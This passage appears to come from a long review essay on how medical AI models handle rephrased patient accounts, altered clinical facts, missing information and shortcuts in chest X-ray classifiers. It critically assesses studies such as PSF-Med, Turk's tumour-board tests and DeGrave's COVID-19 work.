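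In 84 of the socioeconomic retellings, Gemini mistakenly pasted the whole original case after the patient's story. The models still did 6.8 points worse on these than on the clinical retellings, and missing facts can't explain that gap because every original sentence was included. The clinical retellings could have been easier than the original cases, though, if they often supplied words like "disinhibition". Running the models on the original cases as well would show how much of the gap comes from this.

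Singh and colleagues had Gemini write the clinical versions at a *temperature* of 0.25 and the patient versions at 0.90. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, so the patient versions may be harder to follow simply because the writing is more erratic. The study shows that these models do worse on the patient versions, but it doesn't show that the patient's voice is the cause. Testing that would require neutral retellings written at 0.90 and matched in length to the patient versions.

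The retellings are also artificial. In the cultural voice, the shopkeeper compares the words he can't find to shy birds in a thicket, and the physicians rated this voice the least realistic. Only trials with real users can show how much the problem affects people who describe symptoms in their own way.

### Rewriting the account before answering

Singh and colleagues also tried several ways to close the gap. The most successful had the model rewrite the patient's story as a clinical case and then answer from the rewrite alone. The table shows average accuracy for the 11 models that could follow the rewriting instructions.

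| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Both of the above | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Extract the facts into a fixed form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

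The fixed form narrows the gap between the clinical and patient voices about as much as rewriting does, but mainly by lowering accuracy in the clinical voice. It also lowers accuracy for patients who speak plainly. Rewriting raises accuracy by 3.9 points in the patient voices and lowers it by 1.2 in the clinical voice. Part of the gain comes from the original exam question, which the models saw alongside the rewrite but which was often missing from the patient's version. On the 207 cases where both patient versions already contained that question, rewriting still narrowed the gap by 3.3 points.

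The models can translate a patient's account fairly well, but the translation helps them only if they write it down first. This suggests that they have much of the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it to ordinary speech.

But rewriting creates a new risk, because the models add details that a clinical case normally contains, even when the patient didn't give them. About a third of the rewrites of patient accounts included a numerical age that the patient hadn't stated, and half of these ages were off by eight years or more. An invented vital sign, laboratory value or dose appeared in 19% to 29% of the rewrites, depending on the voice. A clinic that used this method would need to keep the patient's own words next to the rewrite, as Singh and colleagues recommend, and check every number against them.

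Developers can also train a model on varied wording. *RetiJev* (2026) describes small models for grading eye disease. One trained only on standard notes answered 99.6% of questions correctly on such notes, 83.0% on paraphrases and 78.1% on paraphrases by a different language model. Adding one paraphrase of each training case raised the last two figures to 99.5% and 97.4%. This is an impressive gain from a small change, though on a narrow task. It may not carry over to patients' own messages, which probably differ more from standard notes than a language model's paraphrases do.

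### Typos, tone and gender in triage advice

Small changes can matter too. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues took 61 questions from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit and altered them in nine ways, including adding typos, extra spaces, and hesitant or colourful language, and changing the patient's gender. Four models answered the messages, and the researchers recorded whether each reply recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral.

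The researchers also asked the models the unaltered questions again and counted only the changes in advice beyond those that repetition produced. Advice about managing at home changed in an extra 7.0% of cases with typos, 6.4% with extra spaces, 7.8% with the gender swapped and 12.9% with colourful language. On average across all nine alterations, the models wrongly told patients who needed care to stay at home in about 4% more cases. With extra spaces, errors were about 7% more common for female patients than for male ones.

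The typos and spaces are the cleanest of these tests, because they can hardly change anyone's medical condition. The colourful language is less clean because it can make a symptom sound more severe. According to a follow-up from the same group, the instruction was to add words like "really" and "very", which can turn "tired" into "very tired". But this can't explain the result, because more severe symptoms should have led to more care, and the models more often reduced it. Gender can matter medically even in diseases that affect both sexes. One of the paper's sample messages comes from a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters who asks when she would need a drug to prevent strokes, and a widely used risk score for that decision has counted being female as a risk factor.

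### Rephrased questions about the same X-ray

When the patient's data is an image, researchers can reword the question without changing the data. *PSF-Med* pairs 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam with 92,856 rephrasings. On the American X-rays, the most consistent model switched its answer between yes and no for 3.3% of rephrasings, and the least consistent did so for 36.8%.

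These percentages apparently count single rephrasings, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. Google's MedGemma-4B flipped on 13.1% of rephrasings of questions about the Spanish X-rays. Each question had about four, so if flips were independent, the share of questions with at least one flip would be

1 − (1 − 0.131)⁴ ≈ 43%

Elsewhere the paper reports a consistent figure, a flip rate of 42.4% for this model on Spanish X-rays. So if several clinicians each phrased the same question differently, at least one would get a contradictory answer for about two in five questions.

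Swapping in a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", caused the fewest flips, at 6% to 8%. Changing "Is there X?" to a phrasing such as "Is there any sign of X?" raised the rate to 25% to 35%. So the models mostly treat the two terms as names for the same condition, but the phrasing of the question changes how much evidence they need to answer yes. The phrasing might affect radiologists too, since "any sign of" arguably requires less evidence. Language models rather than radiologists judged which rephrasings kept the meaning, and some of the flips may be reasonable.

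The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to trace part of the problem in MedGemma-4B to one internal feature. Its activity was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". It seems to respond to formal phrasing rather than to particular words, because "Any evidence of X here?" activated it only weakly. When the feature is active, the model is less likely to answer yes. In 158 cases where a rephrasing had flipped the answer, undoing the change in this feature reversed an average of 45% of the shift towards the new answer, but restored the original answer in only 23 cases. Switching the feature off reduced the flip rate on the American X-rays from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

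Putting every question into one standard template worked almost as well, reducing flips to 12.4% with a loss of 0.6 points, and it requires no access to the model's internals. The model always gives the same answer to the same input, so the remaining flips presumably occurred because the template kept whatever name each question used for the finding.

### Steady answers from a model that ignores the image

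A model can pass an invariance test by always giving the same answer, so a low flip rate can come from ignoring the X-ray. *PSF-Med* tested for this by replacing the X-rays with blank images. MedGemma-27B flipped on about half as many questions as MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%), but it also gave the same answer to a blank image 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for MedGemma-4B.

Some of this is to be expected, because most patients don't have most conditions, so "no" is often the right answer to the real X-ray and a natural one to a blank image. Substituting an X-ray for which the correct answer is the opposite is more informative. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) did this in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* with several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models had to say whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal, given the image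 and accompanying clinical text.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered fairly consistently across four wordings of the task, with kappas of about 0.75 in one set of experiments and 0.95 in another. When the researchers swapped in an X-ray from the opposite class, accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%, but when they swapped the text instead, it fell to 18% and 17%. Both models also scored 83% on the text alone, so the text evidently contained most of the information they needed, and relying on it was reasonable. A radiologist would still be expected to notice that the note and the X-ray disagreed. If a hospital attached the wrong patient's note, these models would usually report the wrong patient's condition, however the question was worded.

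Overall accuracy can also hide instability. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested models that answer questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. This can happen when the changes cancel out. If a model gets 70 of 100 cases right, and rewording makes 10 of those wrong and 10 others right, it still scores 70, but 20 patients have a different result. For SlideChat, the steadiest of these models, removing the slide had no detectable effect on accuracy either.

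Most of the evidence on wording comes from small or old models. Singh and Alkaeed and their colleagues tested only open models, and the strongest model in the triage study was GPT-4. In *PSF-Med*, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 19.3% and 22.8% of rephrasings of American questions, but the researchers gave them only the 500 questions on which other models flipped most. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that stronger models handle rewording better, but they come from a single yes-or-no task in which the text revealed much of the answer. These results don't show whether the best current models would diagnose the shopkeeper correctly if given his own words.

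### Whether clinicians are unaffected by wording

Clinicians don't pass these tests perfectly either. One experiment changed a patient's manner but kept her words the same. Internists watched her give a history of chest pain in either a businesslike or a histrionic style. After seeing the laboratory results, both groups thought heart disease about equally likely, but 93% of those who saw the businesslike version would have investigated her heart, compared with 53% of those who saw the histrionic one.

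Medical vocabulary affects the public too. In *The Role of Medical Language in Changing Public Perceptions of Illness*, people rated established disorders as slightly more serious under their everyday names than under their medical ones (6.90 against 6.46 on a ten-point scale), and as rarer (79 people in 1,000 against 129). Someone who asks a chatbot about a "heart attack" and reads a reply about "myocardial infarction" may form a different impression of the illness.

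*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) directly compared four models with 36 medical students, who stood in for clinicians, on 800 versions of patient cases. The models appeared more sensitive than the students to gender and tone. The students were more sensitive to format, and recommended fewer tests and more care at home when they read a conversation or summary written by a language model. This is worrying because hospitals increasingly use such summaries.

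The finding about gender and tone is less certain because of how the researchers measured stability. They used *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the answer to one version of a case helps predict the answer to the other. A model that recommended tests for every patient, however the case was worded, would be perfectly stable but score zero because its answers never varied. The models recommended tests for nearly everyone, so their low scores may partly reflect how little their answers varied.

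The students also never saw two versions of the same case, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from disagreement between people, which was considerable. A fairer comparison would give each clinician both versions several weeks apart, along with some unchanged cases to measure how often clinicians change their answers anyway. Researchers could then count changed answers in the same way for clinicians and models.

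## Experiments that change the clinical facts

In a sensitivity test, researchers change a clinical fact instead of the wording, and the model's answer should change as a clinician's would. For example, an oncologist who learns that a patient's breast tumour doesn't overproduce the protein HER2 will stop recommending drugs that target it. A model that keeps recommending them may use the term "HER2-positive" fluently, but it isn't using the tumour's HER2 status to choose treatment, which is what makes the term useful.

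The system's answer should also change by the right amount. Some findings settle a diagnosis, others make it slightly more or less likely, and many make no difference. A full test should therefore include added facts that a clinician would ignore.

### Altered cancer cases

Hospitals hold *tumour boards*, meetings at which specialists agree on a treatment plan for each patient with cancer. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) uses 224 tumour-board cases, each with a long patient record and a list of treatments that expert oncologists agreed on. Turk altered the records in five ways. Some changes reversed or deleted a *biomarker*, a measurable feature of the tumour that guides treatment, such as HER2. Others added a treatment that had failed, added or removed an operation, or changed the stage of the disease.

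Before testing any model, Turk wrote down how each alteration should change the recommendations, which prevents a researcher from adjusting the rules to fit the results. For a patient whose HER2 result changes from positive to negative, a model scores 1 if it drops every drug that targets HER2, 0.5 if it drops only some of them or only hedges in its reasoning, and 0 if its recommendations stay the same. Another language model compares the two sets of recommendations and assigns the score. The average over all altered cases is the *Causal Sensitivity Score*.

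Turk tested six models, mostly from 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

| Change to the record | Altered cases | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a biomarker result | 129 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Add a treatment that failed | 269 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Delete biomarker results | 80 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Add or remove an operation | 306 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
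| Change the stage | 5 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Turk compared these scores with an existing rubric, which measures how well a model's recommendations for the original patient cover the treatments that the oncologists agreed on:

0.6 × R_strong + 0.2 × R_tacit + 0.15 × (1 − V) + 0.05 × P

R_strong and R_tacit are the shares of clearly agreed and tacitly agreed treatments, respectively, that the model recommends. V is the rate at which it recommends treatments the oncologists rejected, and P is the plausibility of its other suggestions. The formula does not account for what the model would recommend for a different patient.

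Two very different systems can therefore get the same rubric score. Suppose one recommends a HER2 drug to every woman with breast cancer, while the other checks the HER2 result first. For a woman with a HER2-positive tumour, both recommend the agreed drug. Their recommendations differ only if someone changes the result to negative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored 0.575 on the rubric, but their sensitivity scores were 0.394 and 0.309. About three quarters of that gap comes from cases where the record showed that an earlier treatment had failed. GPT-5.4 was less likely than Sonnet to adjust its plan in these cases, scoring 0.582 to Sonnet's 0.766.

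According to Turk, the rubric and the sensitivity score rank the six models in nearly opposite orders. The rank correlation is −0.49, but with six models this could easily be chance (p = 0.36). Leaving the operation cases, which make up 39% of the total, out of the averages brings the correlation to about zero. The rubric would then not predict sensitivity, which is still a good reason to measure both.

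There are good reasons to doubt the operation cases. Turk calls the models' failure on them a universal safety blind spot, which would be serious because cancer treatment depends heavily on whether a surgeon has already removed the tumour. But software made the changes by searching for fixed patterns in the text. It could delete the entry for an operation and leave later notes that describe the patient as "post-op", so a careful reader would conclude that an entry was missing. It also inserted operations intended to cure into the records of patients whose cancer had already spread. Three medical professionals reviewed 49 of the operation cases, and 29 were each flagged as medically incoherent by at least one reviewer. In the other 20, the reviewers' scores still average only 0.10, but the sample is small, and some of those records may contain traces of the original facts.

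The results for reversed biomarkers are more trustworthy because the judging model agreed fairly well with the majority of the reviewers on those cases (kappa 0.67, compared with 0.16 on the operation cases). But no oncologist took the same test, and no clinician had independently vetted Turk's scoring rules, so it is unclear how a good specialist would score.

Turk also let the models look up sections of the record themselves in 100 of the operation cases. Five of the six models improved, with Sonnet rising from 0.070 to 0.273. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050 even though it retrieved the same sections as the others. These are the same questionable cases, so the scores don't show how well the models treat cancer, but they suggest that a model can retrieve a fact without using it.

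None of Turk's alterations was designed to be irrelevant, so the test can detect a model's failure to respond to important facts but not an excessive response to unimportant ones.

### How far a finding should move a diagnosis

Probability theory has a rule for how much a new finding should change a doctor's mind:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the finding is among patients with the disease, divided by how common it is among similar patients without it. Suppose a woman has sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and her doctor thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that she has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then notices that one of her calves is swollen. If 30% of such patients with a clot have a swollen calf and 5% of those without one do (invented figures), the ratio is 6, the odds become 6 to 4, and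 the probability rises to 60%. If the doctor had instead found that pressing on her chest reproduced the pain, and this were half as common with a clot as without one, the probability would have fallen to 11%. A finding with a ratio of 1 should leave the probability unchanged.

Doctors rarely know these ratios, and medical schools don't expect students to calculate them. Some schools use a *script concordance test*, named after illness scripts, to compare students' judgments with those of experienced doctors. Each question gives a case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding. The student rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, typically from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. An answer's score is usually the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

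The table below shows how a panel of ten experts might respond to three findings in the woman with chest pain. The numbers are again invented.

| New finding | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing on her chest reproduces the pain | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Her temperature is normal | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| One calf is swollen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

For the first finding, −1 gets full credit because it was the most popular answer. An answer of 0 scores 3/5, or 0.6, while −2 and +1 score 0.2 each. A model that treats every finding as decisive and answers −2, +2 and +2 would score 0.2, 0 and 1, an average of 40%. A model that always answers 0 would average 53%, even though its answers don't depend on the findings. The experts would average 81%, because they disagree with one another. A score on this kind of test therefore means little without human scores on the same questions.

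McCoy and colleagues' preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten collections, nine of them previously unreleased, with answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The final version, published in NEJM AI in 2025, covers ten models. *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

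The models chose the ends of the scale too often. Those trained to reason step by step also "Underused the 0 response" (quoted in Pittman, *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*), which means they treated irrelevant findings as evidence. A chatbot that does this could lead a doctor to order an unnecessary scan because of a detail that an experienced colleague would have ignored.

Part of this could be a difference in how models and doctors use a five-point scale. If a model and a doctor both estimate that a finding raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the model might rate it +2 and the doctor +1. Asking both for a probability before and after the finding would show whether it is. PcMED Project also suggests that training models to explain their thinking may make them less flexible. Two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, did worse than GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model,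 but o3, another reasoning model, came first.

It also doesn't mean much that models score lower on these questions than on ordinary medical exams. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* (Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues, 2017) compared the format with short-answer questions about clinical cases. French students scored higher on script concordance in cardiology (13.5 against 11.4 out of 20) but slightly lower in gynaecology (10.8 against 11.4). The comparison with doctors on the same questions is much better evidence.

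All the models scored here date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) included the 750 questions in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks and ran newer models on it, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Their overall rankings are based on how often each model beats the others, so the rankings can't show whether newer models have closed the gap with attending physicians.

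### Removing the correct answer

A multiple-choice exam only requires a model to find the best option listed, but a doctor also has to notice when every option is wrong. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. In the paper's example, the correct answer had been "Reassurance", so a model that understood that the patient needed nothing more should reject the other original options.

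This experiment tests whether the model compares each option with the patient's condition or only with the other options. A model that only ranks the options can do very well on ordinary questions, since the correct one usually ranks first, but it has no cut-off below which it rejects them all. The patient's condition doesn't change, so this is not strictly a sensitivity test.

| Model | Correct on the original 68 | Correct after the change |
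|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers, but the article's text and table disagree about which model lost how many. The confidence intervals also seem to be based on 74 questions instead of 68, because all their endpoints are multiples of 1/74. These errors don't undermine the main result, because Llama's loss is far too large to be luck. Bedi and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1's decline statistically significant, but its net loss of six questions could be luck. Under an exact version of their test, that loss is significant only if the model got none of the questions right that it had previously got wrong.

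Bedi told PsyPost that the idea came from an earlier comparison in which most models struggled with clinical decisions. Her team suspected that such tasks require more than pattern matching, and they interpret the lower scores as a sign that models rely on patterns instead of reasoning. The results also fit a milder explanation, that models reason about the patient but stop once an option looks good enough. The two reasoning models lost the fewest correct answers, so current models may well do better than those tested in March and April 2025.

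### Whether altered questions are fair

One objection to this test is that doctors don't choose treatments from a list of four options, one of which is "none". People who take exams learn to pick the best answer available, and a model trained on thousands of exam questions may have learned that "none" is rarely right. If so, choosing the second-best treatment in the test wouldn't imply that the model would give it to a patient.

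The 32 questions that failed the clinician's check strengthen this objection. Presumably another option was still defensible in many of them, and a second clinician might have rejected more. No doctors took the altered questions. If doctors also chose the second-best option, the test would reveal little about how models differ from people.

To separate exam technique from medical understanding, researchers could run a control that replaces one of the *wrong* options with "None of the other answers" and keeps the correct one. If accuracy also fell here, the unfamiliar phrase would be part of the problem. If accuracy fell only when the phrase replaced the correct answer, the models would be failing to reject bad options. A second control would remove the options and ask for a free-text answer.

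However, if exam technique explains why models fail the altered questions, it probably also explains part of their success on the original ones. In that case, a hospital can't treat a MedQA score of 90% as a measure of clinical ability. Warner and colleagues found further evidence that the format matters. The order of the options affected models' answers, especially those of smaller models and Grok 4, although it has nothing to do with the patient.

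Researchers can avoid awkward alterations to existing questions by writing new ones. M-ARC, a benchmark in the same suite, has 100 questions about unusual cases, designed to catch models that apply familiar reasoning too rigidly. Models averaged 36.8% on M-ARC and 78.4% on MedQA. This gap overstates how rigid the best models are, because unusual cases are also harder in general and the averages include many small models.

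Ordinary test items also have faults. In *Using ChatGPT in Psychiatry to Design Script Concordance Tests*, 102 residents and teaching physicians reviewed several items, and about a quarter did not approve of the scenario in one written by experts. Only 49% correctly identified whether ChatGPT had written that item. Altered items should meet the same standard as existing ones, and clinicians should check both.

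### Cases with too little information

MedQA unintentionally tests whether models recognize when they lack the information to answer, because some of its questions refer to images that the benchmark leaves out. A physician who reviewed a sample of questions for Warner and colleagues found one about a healthy 23-year-old woman who is embarrassed about the appearance of her nails. The question mentions a photograph and asks which other finding she is most likely to have. Without the photograph, there is almost no basis for choosing an answer. A model can still get the mark by guessing, but it gets no credit for asking to see the photograph.

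Another question that the physician considered unanswerable is less clear-cut. A 63-year-old man has chest pain, an irregular pulse of 136 and a blood pressure of 85/55, and the heart tracing is missing. A cardiologist might still choose an answer, because a fast, irregular pulse with such low blood pressure suggests a dangerous rhythm that doctors often treat with an electric shock. Whether there is enough information is itself a clinical judgement, so a fair test would need several clinicians to agree on it.

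Some benchmarks include such questions on purpose. MetaMedQA, which is also in the suite, has 1,373 questions and lets models choose an option that expresses uncertainty. Turk's deleted biomarkers are a more realistic version, since results often go missing from real records. A sensible oncologist would order the test again or make the plan depend on its result. The six models scored between 0.23 and 0.41 on these cases. These scores are weak evidence because the judging model agreed with the medical reviewers barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.07).

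Another way to test this is to reveal the facts of a case gradually. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a 2026 study of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. The models were getting better at naming the final diagnosis when they had comprehensive information, but they still did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when they had little. This is worrying because doctors need that list most at the start, when it determines which tests they order. If a disease is missing from the list, they may never order the test that would reveal it.

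### Organs and diseases that do not exist

Researchers can also test models on things that don't exist, so that no model can have memorised the answers. For example, they can invent a gland, write a textbook chapter about it and set four-option exam questions on the chapter, then give a model the questions without the chapter. A model guessing at random would score about 25%. One that scored much higher would have to be using clues in the questions, such as the correct option often being the longest or sounding most like real physiology.

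A high score would show that a model can earn marks on an exam without having the concept being tested. It would also raise the question of how many marks the model earns this way on exams about real organs. It would not show that the model accepts the gland as real, since the format forces it to choose an answer. Doctors should take the same exam, because they may be able to use the same clues.

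An invented disease in a patient's notes is closer to a clinical problem, since real notes contain misspelt names and copying errors. A user might ask how to treat a man with "Tessler-Brandt syndrome", a made-up name, and a chatbot might reply with a drug and a dose. The model might not distinguish diseases it has information about from phrases that merely sound like diseases. That would be a concept mismatch, because a concept of a disease has to exclude things as well as include them. Alternatively, the model might detect that the name is unfamiliar but answer as asked, because its training rewarded helpful replies more than objections. The reply would then be evidence of compliance and show very little about the model's concepts.

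Follow-up questions can help tell these explanations apart. In a new conversation, researchers could ask whether Tessler-Brandt syndrome is a recognised disease, without implying that anyone has it. If the model says no, compliance is the likelier explanation for its first reply. They could also repeat the original request with a warning that the notes may contain errors. If the invented treatments mostly disappeared, the model must have been able to tell the fake disease from a real one. They could also compare the model's advice with and without the fake disease in the notes. A model that mentions the syndrome but leaves the treatment unchanged has done less harm than one that prescribes for it.

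A wrong prescription is equally dangerous to the patient under both explanations. The difference matters to developers because clearer instructions may fix compliance but can't supply a distinction that the model lacks. A human doctor may also reasonably assume that an unfamiliar disease name in a colleague's letter is real, since there are thousands of rare diseases, but she would look it up before prescribing anything.

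Some of Turk's faulty records accidentally test the same thing. When the software added surgery intended to cure a patient whose cancer had already spread, a model that kept its plan scored 0, while one that accepted the surgery and adjusted its plan as the rule required scored 1. The scoring therefore rewarded the gullibility that a test with a made-up disease is meant to expose. Turk plans to give half credit to models that point out the contradiction and keep their plan. A better test would mix believable changes with impossible ones and give full credit only to models that act on the believable changes and question the rest.

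## What image classifiers use to recognise disease

A researcher can change "HER2-positive" to "HER2-negative" in a text with a few keystrokes, but removing the signs of a collapsed lung from an X-ray without leaving traces requires another AI model. Early evidence about what image classifiers rely on was therefore less direct than the evidence for text models. It usually came from groups of patients on whom a classifier did badly, or hospitals where it stopped working.

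### Patients without a chest drain

A radiologist found the chest drain shortcut by looking through a classifier's mistakes. According to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so that the researchers could score the classifier separately on images with and without one.

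The classifier's overall AUROC for detecting pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published result for this type of classifier. It was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

Poor results in a subgroup don't prove that a model uses a shortcut. In the same study, a hip fracture classifier caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, probably because subtle fractures are hard to see. That explanation seems less likely for untreated pneumothoraces, because the classifier did better on images with a drain. A drain lets the lung re-expand, which should make the remaining air harder to spot. The labels may also have contributed to the difference. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific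 Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images in this collection carry positive labels after treatment. If the air has gone, the drain may be the only thing left in the image that predicts the label.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports the same gap in a second large collection. The gap can also look like a difference between the sexes. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for men and women, who had drains at different rates in the data. The difference in performance was significant in the original data but not after the researchers balanced the sexes for drains. A small difference could remain, but a hospital that knew only about the original difference might have looked for an anatomical cause.

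Subgroup analysis requires someone to suspect the shortcut and label it. One of the standard collections has no drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* trained a second classifier to detect drains and kept only the X-rays with the most extreme scores. This classifier had an AUROC of 0.84 on just 60 test images. Grouping images automatically can help. In the original study, 17% of the pneumothorax images in a cluster with many errors showed drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. Someone still had to look at the images to see what those in each cluster had in common.

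### COVID-19 classifiers at a new hospital

During the first year of the pandemic, many research groups reported classifiers that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and investigated what the networks had learned.

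The first dataset followed a common design, with 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Anything that distinguished the two sources, such as an arrow drawn on a journal figure, therefore also predicted the disease. The second dataset still took its negative X-rays from one hospital and its positive ones from several, although it looked safer because all of them came from the Valencia region of Spain.

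DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on new X-rays from its own dataset and then on the other dataset. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for networks trained on the first dataset, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the second. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost about half their advantage over guessing in the first case and 60% in the second.

A fall like this could simply mean that the Spanish X-rays were harder to classify. The journal figures may have shown unusually obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and simpler networks did no better.

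The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. *Saliency maps*, which colour the parts of an image that most influence a model's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the *laterality markers*, letters that label the patient's left or right side. To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimate for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to roughly 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The positive patient's estimate fell but stayed near 99%, so the network was using other cues as well. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, also raised that patient's estimate.

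These edits show that the markers and the shoulders affected the output, which neither the external test nor the saliency maps could establish. But the reported figures come from individual X-rays, so they don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis.

An external test can also miss a shortcut that works at both the original and the new hospitals. Networks could identify the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If sicker patients are more often X-rayed in bed, for example, a classifier could use the beam's direction as a sign of disease at any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. They didn't measure that share directly, but the inference is reasonable if shortcuts also produced some of the performance that remained at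 the new hospitals.

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital contribute both positive and negative X-rays. There is some evidence that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that could respond only to particular cues, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. These cues predicted COVID-19 in a dataset assembled by computer scientists but not in three curated by medical professionals. This result doesn't rule out shortcuts based on other cues, however. One of the three curated datasets also supplied the positive X-rays in DeGrave's Spanish dataset, where combining them with negatives from elsewhere was enough to create new shortcuts.

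### Altering X-rays with generative models

Researchers can now alter a whole X-ray instead of pasting patches onto it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses an image generator to show the same chest as if the beam had come from the other direction. The researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lung on data in which beam direction predicted the label to varying degrees. As this bias increased, AUROC declined gradually on ordinary X-rays but fell towards chance on the altered ones, so a developer who tested only on ordinary X-rays would have underestimated how much the classifiers relied on beam direction.

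Adding altered images to the training data reduced the classifiers' reliance on the beam's direction without making them less accurate. The researchers used different generators for training and testing, because a classifier might otherwise learn to handle only one generator's edits. Any generator may still change more than it should. If it also makes the fluid fainter when it reverses the beam's apparent direction, the classifier should give a lower score.

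Altered images can also show that a model infers an object from a disease, the reverse of the drain shortcut. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier still reported medical devices after an image generator had removed them from the X-ray. The researchers think this happened because devices and fluid around the lung often appeared together in the training data. If so, a correct report of a device on an ordinary X-ray would be weak evidence that the classifier had detected the device.

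### Answering questions without the image

Vision-language models may also use the question as a shortcut. A model asked whether a chest X-ray shows fluid can draw on how often the answer to such questions is "yes".

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. It invented diseases more often than it reported normal results, and the diseases it commonly invented included heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could still report a cancer.

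The models also kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual benchmark accuracy when the images were removed. This figure overstates the problem because it includes correct guesses. On one medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy but only about half of its advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage is legitimate, because medical questions often describe the patient in words.

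Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. GPT-5.1 scored 41.1% on the remaining questions. They present this as a large fall, but it is also evidence that the model uses images. A model that gave the same answers with and without the images would have scored zero, and luck alone would be unlikely to produce 41%.

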